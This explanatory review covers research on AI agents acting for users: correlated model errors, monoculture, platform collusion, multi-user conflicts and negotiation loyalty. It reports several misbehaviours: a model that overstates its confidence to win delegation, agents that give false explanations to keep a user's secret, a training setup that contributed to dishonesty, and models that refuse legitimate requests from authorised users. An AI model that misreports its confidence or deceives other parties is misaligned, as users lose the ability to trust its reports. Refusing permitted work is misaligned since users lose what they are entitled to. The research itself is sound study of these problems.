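The researchers gave a language model the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success. The model reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the tasks it would probably complete, and also on 56 per cent of those it would probably fail. The theory predicts even more bluffing in many of these situations. The model bluffed less because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

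At these rates, a user can take the agent's doubts seriously but learns little from its confidence. If half the tasks are ones the agent would probably complete, a confident report raises the chance that a task is one of them only from 50 to 64 per cent, while a report of low confidence cuts it to 4 per cent.

In a further experiment, the model estimated its chances of correctly answering real multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82 per cent but got 73 per cent right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. An auditor who only asked the model how sure it was would have measured about half the overconfidence that a user would meet.

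Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's way of reporting would eliminate 68 per cent of what a trusting user could gain from an honest agent. A user who knew how the agent distorts its reports would recover only 29 per cent of that loss. The rest can't be recovered because the reports no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. However, these calculations use a formula to represent the user, and the model was playing an agent with an interest in fees. An ordinary assistant may have no such interest, although training on users' approval could have a similar effect.

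Overconfidence of this size is easy to detect if the user knows the right answers. When the model gave an answer with at least 90 per cent confidence during the game, it was right only 74 per cent of the time. Checking about 36 such answers would give a user an 80 per cent chance of finding that the stated confidence was too high, compared with the 3,136 purchases she needs to find a 1 per cent bias in prices.

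## Shared errors: why the mistakes of one model do not average out

A user who distrusts her agent's confidence can ask for a second opinion. This often works with human agents. Suppose a thousand estate agents each value a similar house. One overrates gardens, another relies on an old sale nearby, and a third is in a hurry. Many of the valuations are wrong, but the high ones partly cancel the low ones, so the average is close to the truth. If a thousand copies of one AI model value the houses instead, and the model overrates gardens, nearly all the valuations are too high. Errors that occur together like this, and so do not cancel out when averaged, are called correlated errors.

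Correlated errors matter when many agents' judgements are pooled, as in a market price, and when one very bad day would be harder to bear than the same losses spread over years. Hadfield and Koh warn that firms could become more fragile if AI agents' errors are more correlated than those of their human staff. Correlation does not change a single user's expected loss, since an agent that is wrong one time in ten exposes her to the same risk whether or not other people's agents fail on the same day.

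### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Let *v* be the variance of one agent's error and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two agents. A correlation of zero means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of one means that they always move together. When *N* agents' errors are added, the variance of the total has *N* terms of size *v* and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of size *ρv*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives

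variance of the average error = *v*[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

As *N* grows, (1 − *ρ*)/*N* shrinks towards zero, but *ρ* stays where it is. The effective number of independent agents is the number of unrelated agents whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

However large *N* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Suppose that one agent's valuation of a house is typically off by $10,000 (one standard deviation).

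| Correlation *ρ* | Ten agents are worth | Typical error of their average | A million agents are worth | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $3,200 | 1,000,000 | $10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | $4,400 | 10 | $3,200 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | $6,800 | 2.5 | $6,300 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | $8,500 | 1.4 | $8,400 |
| 1 | 1 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

Human agents are not independent either, since they take the same courses and read the same news. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging across a million of them reduces error about as much as averaging across ten independent agents. That is still seven times the equivalent number at a correlation of 0.7. The formula also applies to valuations, trades and predictions of voters' views, but it assumes that each agent's errors average zero over many tasks. If every agent always overpays by 1 per cent, the average price paid is also 1 per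 cent too high, whatever the correlation.

### Copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation among copies of a model in a simulated prediction market. Traders in such a market buy shares that pay out if an answer is right, and the price serves as their joint estimate. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, traded on batches of 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

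The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2 per cent). Markets of five, twenty and forty copies did about as well.

Much of the correlation came from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, before and after it was trained to give answers people prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The training also raised the larger version's accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, so each copy improved while the copies became less diverse as a group.

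Providers can partly reduce this correlation. Making Llama's word choice more random cut its correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. Adding more randomness cut the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62 per cent. Telling the agents to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a detectable loss of accuracy. Even then, ten agents provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

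### Models from different companies

Mixing models helps more than adding copies of one model, but the benefit is limited. When Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, the correlation between models was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. These models are far weaker than current ones. The test also covered misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation because models trained on much the same web pages will have absorbed the same misconceptions.

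Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covered more models and a wider range of questions. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs. On the multiple-choice questions, they looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong, because two good models agree on most other questions simply by being right. In the set with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random picking among the three wrong answers. In the set with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some agreement above chance is expected, since a good test includes wrong answers that tempt people too, but some of the matches are hard to explain that way. A model from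 Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

In both multiple-choice sets, models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors than models from different companies. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the researchers controlled for company.

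Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios that varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers removed the part of each trade explained by the gap, then correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, and coming from the same company made no reliable difference. The researchers report that two capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from the same company. By their estimates, an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

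Two separate methods therefore suggest that better models behave more alike. The evidence that changing provider does not help is weaker. At most four of the 21 pairs in the trading study came from the same company, too few to rule out an effect that Kim and colleagues found in much larger sets. The remaining part of each trade was also not necessarily a mistake, because two capable models may both respond sensibly to the same analyst's report. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that counting providers may overstate a system's diversity, so an auditor should measure how similarly the models behave.

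Similar behaviour can be useful when it is right. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders, all using one model, gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times the error under random trading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. Human traders who all read the same rumour might make similar errors. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how well they followed instructions.

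### Whether people pick up the errors

Shared errors would spread further if people who consult AI models adopted those errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old models now, forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The real difference is probably smaller. The human figures come from other research, and when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly thought it unlikely errs in the same direction.

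Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After accounting for this, Spiro found no reliable influence from the models. However, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, whereas people who know less about a subject might defer to them more.

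In a further comparison across five subject areas, the human crowd's biases closely resembled the models' biases before ChatGPT, but not afterwards. Spiro infers that the influence ran from people to models, which learned existing human biases from their training data. Five areas are too few to establish this, but if true, it would help explain why models from competing companies share so many errors.

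### Why a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can make decisions worse on average even if the algorithm is better than what each decision-maker used before. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

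Suppose there are three candidates, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the models of imperfect ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

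| This firm uses | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| The algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. But when both adopt it, each gets $61,800 instead of the $62,100 it would have had with its own evaluators. The firm that hires second no longer has a separate evaluator, who might have noticed an excellent candidate whom the first ranking put last.

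The loss in this example is only half a per cent. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. If every source is more likely than not to put two candidates in the right order, the firms' separate choices produce at least half the value of the best possible combination of sources. They find this reassuring, but the limit still allows a loss of up to half the value. The guarantee weakens as sources become systematically wrong about some candidates, and in the extreme there is no limit. Users of a single model have reason to worry about this kind of shared bias.

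Users can also get in one another's way when their agents all pick the same quiet restaurant. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studies this with a game in which players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. As more players used a leading model, its advantage over a weaker one shrank. In a pilot, the researchers gave agents private random numbers to make their choices less alike, but few choices followed the numbers, and the advantage did not return.

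### Comparing agents with one another

An owner can compare her estate agent's sale with similar ones to remove the effect of luck that all the sales shared. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that competition between agents is valuable only for the information it provides.

Comparing two agents' results cancels out conditions that affect both, but if the agents are copies of one AI model, it also cancels out the faults they share. Suppose a flaw makes an agent overpay by $20 for every flight, and fares rise by $60 in a holiday week. If a user compares her fare with that of a friend who has the same agent, both fares include the extra $60 and the extra $20. The fares match, so both users conclude that their agents did well. Comparison with a different model would reveal only the part of the flaw that the two models do not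 share.

*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) analyses a related problem among employees who work hard to build a reputation. A colleague's good result may mean conditions were easy, which makes an employee's own success less impressive. It may also mean the whole group is talented, which reflects well on the employee. The more luck the employees share, the stronger the case for marking each one down when the others do well. If their talents are related and individual results are very noisy, the best rating can instead give each employee credit for colleagues' success.

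Copies of a model are an extreme case of shared talent. Pooling their results makes sense, but the pooled result still has to be checked against an outside standard, such as the fair price an auditor uses.

A second AI model is an imperfect standard for checking an agent's answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key. Suppose an agent answers four-option questions, and the checking model is also wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong. If the two give the same answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the checker approves 30 per cent of the agent's mistakes, compared with 17 per cent if their wrong answers matched only by chance. A checker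 also understates the accuracy of models better than itself, because it marks their right answers wrong when its own answers are mistaken.

### What sellers and platforms gain

If a seller finds wording that sways one AI agent, it will probably sway other copies of the same model too, whereas learning to charm a human broker wins over only that broker. Suppose finding the wording costs the seller $50,000 and each extra sale earns him $5. He needs 10,000 extra sales to recover the cost, which he is unlikely to get through one broker but might get from a million users whose agents share a model.

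*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a market in which a shopping platform and its sellers both learn an agent's biases. Six sellers offer products of different quality, and one agent buys for all consumers. The agent scores each product on quality and price, but adds points for things that should not matter, such as a place near the top of the page or persuasive wording. The platform learns by trial and error how much to let sellers' payments affect its ranking. The sellers learn how much to pay and how aggressively to word their listings. Consumers' gain is the quality of what they buy minus its price.

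| Who learns | Change in consumers' gain |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, consumers benefited. The platform still ranked products by quality, and the makers of better products earned more per sale, so they could spend more on their listings. When both sides learned, the loss was more than twice the 17.4 per cent that the two separate effects add up to. Once payments affected the ranking, sellers of poor products could buy the places that the agent favoured, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent. The platform and sellers never communicated, and each did what brought in more money.

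The size of this loss depends heavily on the assumptions. The agent is a formula in which a top position can add 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. These values reflect tests in which earlier models chose products from the top half of the page 77 per cent of the time. Sharing one agent does not seem essential to the harm, which persisted when three quarters of the consumers were much less susceptible to the biases. Sharing mainly makes the biases easier to discover and more profitable to use.

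### Correcting an error for everyone

The same simulation shows the benefit of repairing a shared agent. The combined learning of the platform and sellers had added 19.7 percentage points to the harm beyond their separate effects. With an agent that considered only quality and price, this extra harm fell to 0.7 points. An AI provider can correct every copy with one update, whereas a professional body that wants a thousand estate agents to stop overrating gardens has to persuade each of them, and some will slip back.

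Someone still has to find the error, and the provider has to want to fix it. An update can also introduce a new error for everyone, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row of a shop's page to favouring the top.

Training several models can prevent some shared failures. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when models trained on the same data can avoid all failing on the same case. Their theory covers models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept and those to reject. If a failure comes from random choices during training, another training run on the same data may get the case right, but more runs will not help if the data lack the necessary examples.

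Suppose one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can recognise only from examples. A sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, and five models trained on the same sample without them could all reject the group's members. If five lenders each collect their own sample of 1,000, the chance that all five miss the group is below 1 per cent. But a single sample of 5,000 has the same chance of missing it, so the protection comes from the additional data, not from the number of models.

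### Uniform and erratic treatment

Even an imperfect shared model can be fairer than human officials in one respect, because it can give two people with the same claim the same answer. With officials, the outcome may depend on who reads the file. But uniform treatment also concentrates mistakes on the same people. If 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, there are 50,000 wrongful rejections in total, however the errors are correlated.

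| Wrongful rejections per person | Lenders err independently | Lenders share one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 people | 90,000 people |
| One to four | 40,950 people | 0 |
| All five | 1 person | 10,000 people |

With the shared model, about 31,000 more people avoid any wrongful rejection than with independent lenders, but 10,000 get no loan. If a rejected applicant loses only the time it takes to fill in another form, the independent lenders do less harm.

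Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of exclusion using real CVs. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random and 75 per cent if every firm had used the same model. Not all of this exclusion is unfair, because some applicants were presumably unsuitable and random rankings would have given them interviews too. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since those who get offers tend to get several and can choose among them.

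*Fairness and randomness in decision-making* defends the complaint of people who never had a chance under a uniform rule. One example is a patient with moderate kidney disease whom a transplant would greatly help. If the strongest claim always wins, she may never have a chance of getting a kidney, however real her need. The paper favours weighted lotteries, in which a stronger claim brings a better chance but not a certain result. This argument supports deliberate chance among people with genuine claims, but gives little support to careless decisions. A borrower whom a shared model has wrongly rejected simply needs someone to reconsider her application without relying on the same model.

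## When the users' interests conflict

Users can lose out even when the agent makes no mistake, because what suits one user does not suit another. By contrast, when a shared model wrongly rejects a borrower, a better model would help her without taking anything from the other applicants.

### One setting for three people

Ann, Ben and Cara jointly own some savings and ask an AI agent to invest them. The agent must choose what share of the money, from 0 to 1, to put into the stock market. Ann wants 0, Ben wants 0.5 and Cara wants 0.7. No choice suits all three, so the agent needs a rule for combining their wishes.

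Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance between the setting and what they want. The total loss is then smallest at the average of their wishes, 0.4. Ann and Cara bear nearly all of that loss, because Ben's wish is close to the average. Cara can reduce her own loss by telling the agent that she wants 1, which raises the average to 0.5.

| Rule and reports | Setting | Ann's loss | Ben's loss | Cara's loss | Total |
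|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all honest | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Average, Cara reports 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Median, Cara reports 0.7 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Ann cannot push back because she already reports the lowest possible number, and Ben has no reason to because he now has exactly what he wants. The agent also has a false record of Cara's wishes. If it later manages her pension, it may take more risk than she likes.

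Using the median, or middle report, removes Cara's reason to exaggerate. Any report she makes above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.5 moves it away from what she wants. This works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite setting and likes the others less the further they are from it. It does not work for someone who would accept all shares or no shares but hates a mixture.

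The median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it gives Ann the same loss that Cara's exaggeration would have caused, and it ignores how far anyone is from the middle. If 51 people want 1 and 49 want 0, the median is 1 and the average is 0.51. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing whose losses matter more. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the general point that a system can perform almost perfectly, and openly, and still serve one group of principals to the detriment of others.

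In a group of a million, one person's exaggeration hardly moves the average. The incentive to exaggerate matters more when people act as an organised bloc, or when one AI system writes thousands of people's reports and exaggerates them all in the same direction. Providers have a similar problem when they train a model on ratings, because some raters may misreport to push the model towards their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes combining cautious estimates of the raters' preferences with a median rule. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks as the data grows.

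### Learning from people who may exaggerate

In an assistance game, an AI system helps a person but must learn what she wants by watching her behaviour. Since both want the same outcome, she has reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The system tries to maximise something like the sum of everyone's satisfaction, while each person cares only about her own, so each may gain by giving a misleading demonstration.

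No rule can remove this problem in general. A theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 implies that a rule under which nobody can ever gain by acting strategically must restrict the outcome to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between rules of those kinds. The median avoids this limit because it assumes single-peaked preferences, and payments between users can also avoid it. Fickinger and colleagues think neither approach fits most of the tasks they have in mind, since people's preferences over complicated behaviour often have several peaks and users do not usually pay one another.

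One might hope that good lies would be too hard to work out. The researchers show that they are easy to find for a common family of learning methods, which make the system's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. A person who wants a certain result should demonstrate

(number of people × what she wants) − (sum of what the others demonstrate)

or the nearest thing she can manage. For Cara this is 3 × 0.7 − (0 + 0.5) = 1.6, so she goes to the limit of 1. Lying does not always pay, however. In a small simulated world that Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an earlier paper with the same main title, used to test the idea, a person did best with an honest demonstration when the other person's tastes overlapped with hers, and with a misleading one when they did not.

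Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation, is an example of a system that received extreme input. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, and they lost nothing by typing things they would not have said elsewhere.

The remedy in both papers is to learn from choices that have consequences for the person who makes them. Suppose the agent first watches Ann, Ben and Cara invest their own money for a year, and that this year matters *β* times as much to Cara as the joint fund does. If the others are honest, she does best by putting the following share of her own money into the stock market, up to a limit of 1:

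(6.3*β* + 1.6)/(9*β* + 1)

When *β* is zero, she exaggerates as much as the limit allows. When the two matter equally she chooses 0.79, and when her own money matters ten times as much she chooses 0.71, almost her true wish. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, people have no reason to mislead under any rule once *β* exceeds *M*. Smaller values of *β* help too. In a vote among three people over three options, a third of the possible preferences leave room for manipulation if voting has no direct consequences, but only a ninth do if the direct consequences matter as much as the result. A message to a chatbot has almost no direct consequences, so an agent that takes typed instructions from a group gets little of this protection.

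### One agent with several bosses

Most language models are also poorly prepared for groups, because their training and message formats assume a single user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with messages from several simulated colleagues. In one test, a chief executive might tell the agent to halt a project while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The agent had to choose which instructions to accept, based on seniority and the company's interests, and then carry them out. In another, it had to protect confidential data, such as salaries, from colleagues who claimed authority they lacked. It also had to find a meeting time that everyone could attend.

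| Score out of 100 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out compatible instructions | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Carrying out conflicting instructions | 91.2 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
| Keeping data from unauthorised users | 98.1 | 99.9 | 97.0 |
| Helping authorised users | 92.9 | 60.4 | 72.8 |
| Arranging a meeting | 80.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 |

Conflict made nearly every model less accurate. The drop was modest for the best models but large for some others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 86 to 62. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret partly by refusing requests from people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did well at both keeping secrets and answering legitimate requests, so a shared agent doesn't have to give up that much usefulness to protect secrets. Secrecy also weakened in longer conversations, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first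 round to 91.1 by the tenth.

These tests had right answers because the researchers had ranked the users or listed who could see what. They measured whether models follow a rule for settling conflicts, and a ranking would not help Ann, Ben and Cara, who are equals. Yang and colleagues say they do not recommend seniority as a general rule, because it could give more power to people who already have power over others.

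### Why acting for both sides needs consent

Unlike a group that shares an agent for a joint task, the two sides of a sale want opposite things on price. Suppose a seller would accept $480,000 for her house and a buyer would pay up to $520,000. An estate agent who acts for both may know both figures. If he tells the buyer that the seller would accept $480,000, he betrays the seller, but if he keeps quiet, he withholds information the buyer would expect a loyal agent to share.

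For this reason, human agents usually need the informed consent of both clients before they act for both. Being asked lets each client look for another agent, ask for a lower fee, or accept a smaller service in which the agent passes on offers and handles the paperwork but gives no advice on price. Consent is not always enough, however, and a lawyer generally cannot represent both sides of the same lawsuit even if they agree.

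Two people who bring the same popular AI model to a negotiation have normally not consented to having it act for both sides. Each side's copy need not have access to the other side's secrets. But the provider decides how good an agent each side can buy, which may matter as much as confidentiality.

### Unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when two AI agents of unequal ability bargain. They collected 100 real products, including phones, cars and houses, and had nine models haggle over a sample of 50. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the buyer's agent knew its budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to agree.

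When a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, acted for both sides, the average discount was about 6 per cent. Giving the buyer a weaker model raised the average payment by 1 to 2 per cent, while giving the seller one lowered it by 7 to 14 per cent. The paper describes the 7 to 14 per cent as lost profit, but it is the fall in the sale price, so the proportional loss of profit would be larger. The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that all the pairings completed, and the average payment was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties may account for much of the differences.

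Weak agents also broke instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for the stronger models. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. Even without such mistakes, agents with bigger budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest.

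These models are now old, and current ones should make fewer such errors. But a gap between the two sides can persist as models improve, as it did between the stronger and weaker versions of Claude in Project Deal. A shop that negotiates all day has more reason to pay for the best model than a customer who buys one sofa.

### Loyalty under pressure

An agent must also resist the person it is talking to. Training usually teaches a model to help whoever sends it messages, but in a negotiation that person may be on the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is asking $15,000 for her car and would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for her minimum, her agent tells him. He then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts and adds that she seems eager to sell.

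Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 tasks of this kind, each with three versions of the instructions. They counted it as a failure if the agent revealed a secret, gave in to pressure, hinted that its client was desperate, put a concession in writing, or exposed a third person's confidences. They also counted refusals of reasonable requests, such as the client's own request for a summary of her notes, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

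Nine models failed in at most about 20 per cent of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 54 per cent, GPT-5 in 71 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 per cent. The last three refused something they should have done in 67 per cent of runs but leaked secrets in only 3 per cent, whereas the nine better models refused wrongly in 14 per cent and leaked in 12 per cent. A client whose agent wrongly refuses to act loses the benefit of delegating, even if her secrets are safe.

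Instructions helped some models and harmed others. Seven rules, which included treating the other side as a stranger whose claims of urgency may be tactics, cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25 to 12 per cent. Under the same rules, models that already refused too much refused even more. The rules also led agents to mistake their own clients for opponents. In 12 tasks designed to provoke this mistake, agents refused the client nine times. Tagging each message with its speaker reduced the refusals to three.

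After trying several kinds of training, Li and Shi conclude that leaking less means refusing more, and that this trade-off is probably inherent in the problem. They cite a similar difficulty at Anthropic, which found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.8, without that training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

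Later work makes the trade-off look less rigid. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, found that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. They then trained small models against an opponent that tried to reconstruct the client's secrets from each reply. The reward was

usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

The training cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points and raised the agents' usefulness by up to 11 points. These figures cover single replies, so they don't show whether the agents could keep a secret through a long conversation. In both studies, the opponents were language models, and a skilled human negotiator might find approaches that the models did not try. Li has a commercial interest in the subject as an employee of Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by telephone.

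An agent can also end up deceiving others to keep a user's secret. In *Trilemma* (2026), personal agents divided up a team's work on behalf of four simulated employees, some of whom privately wanted to avoid a colleague called Bob. Many agents hid this with false explanations about skills or schedules. Others held the same position but declined to explain it, so agents could be loyal to their users without lying. A false explanation also harms the other users, whose agents plan around it.

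### A confidential go-between

An agent can serve both sides well when it does not have to bargain for either. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. Half the pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted it.

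It is safer for the buyer and seller to be frank once they have a deal that neither can change alone. While the price is open, a buyer who needs the address for a product launch hides her deadline, because the seller could use it to ask for more. After the deal, she can admit that she is in a hurry, and the seller can admit that he would like his money soon.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposal left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms, such as when to pay and how to transfer the address, that few people had thought to include. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, against 4.90 in the other group, and also thought it fairer. Earlier computer systems had achieved much less. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better deal, perhaps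 because the pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

The experiment measured how people felt, and nobody had to live with the terms. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, which the other group did not get. The veto is still strong protection, because nobody had to accept a change they disliked. But the experiment does not show that one model could fairly set the price for both sides. The model entered after they had settled the price, when what they told it in confidence could no longer shift money from one to the other.

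### Loyal agents and poor collective results

Suppose each renter in a city has her own perfectly loyal agent. If one agent writes to 50 landlords instead of five, its user hears about more flats. If every agent does this, landlords receive ten times as many messages for the same number of flats, and good applicants are harder to find. This happens even though every agent is loyal, and no user would gain by telling only her own agent to go back to five.

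Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish failures of control, in which an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, in which agents work badly together. Making agents more loyal fixes only failures of control. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, warn that competition could push AI assistants towards aggressive behaviour for the same reason.

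Across four simulated settings, *Worse Together* (2026) found that separate agents for several users often performed worse than one shared agent, partly because requests failed to reach the right agent and work remained unfinished. The size and even the direction of the gap depended on the model and the task. In an experiment with human participants, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) found that groups gained more when AI agents negotiated for them than when the same model only gave advice. People often ignored the advice or made its proposals more cautious. Participants still preferred an adviser that left them in control, and the researchers caution that handing over negotiations could weaken the social feedback that sustains cooperation in the long run.

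Agents can also affect people who shop later. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each customer learns from earlier customers' searches. If agents start asking caterers detailed questions before booking, but the platform records only whether each caterer passed, a caterer who was busy on one date looks the same as one who could not handle an allergy. Later customers may then stop considering a good caterer because of failures irrelevant to their own needs. In the model, making the same kind of search easier helps customers in the long run, but making searches more informative can hurt them unless the platform also records why each caterer failed. More informative searches can also weaken price competition.

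### Shoppers without an assistant

People without an agent may pay for the savings of those who have one. Suppose a car hire firm earns an average of $10 per customer from an optional extra that it adds to the bill unless the customer cancels it. If AI agents cancel it for half the customers, the firm loses an average of $5 per customer and may raise its daily rate by that amount. Customers with an agent still save $5, but those without one pay $5 more than before.

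Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in 30 simulated markets. Every participant was a language model, including the 200 renters in each market, their assistants and the six sellers. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel an extra costing up to $12. Renters also faced a refuelling fee of up to $15, which they could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The researchers ran each market with and without assistants, and with sellers who either kept their terms fixed or adapted them.

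An assistant saved its user $13.70 a day when terms were fixed and $8.70 after sellers adapted. About $5 of the $8.70 came from lower bills, and the rest came from avoiding the $120 that renters spent on taxis when they failed to book a car. Before the main simulation, Huang and Xiao made a forecast using a simpler market in which renters and sellers followed fixed rules.

| Dollars per day, after sellers adapt | Forecast | Simulation |
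|---|---|---|
| Saving for people with assistants | 5.60 | 8.70 |
| Rise in the advertised daily rate | 9.60 | 4.40 |
| Extra cost for people without assistants | 3.60 | 0.40 |

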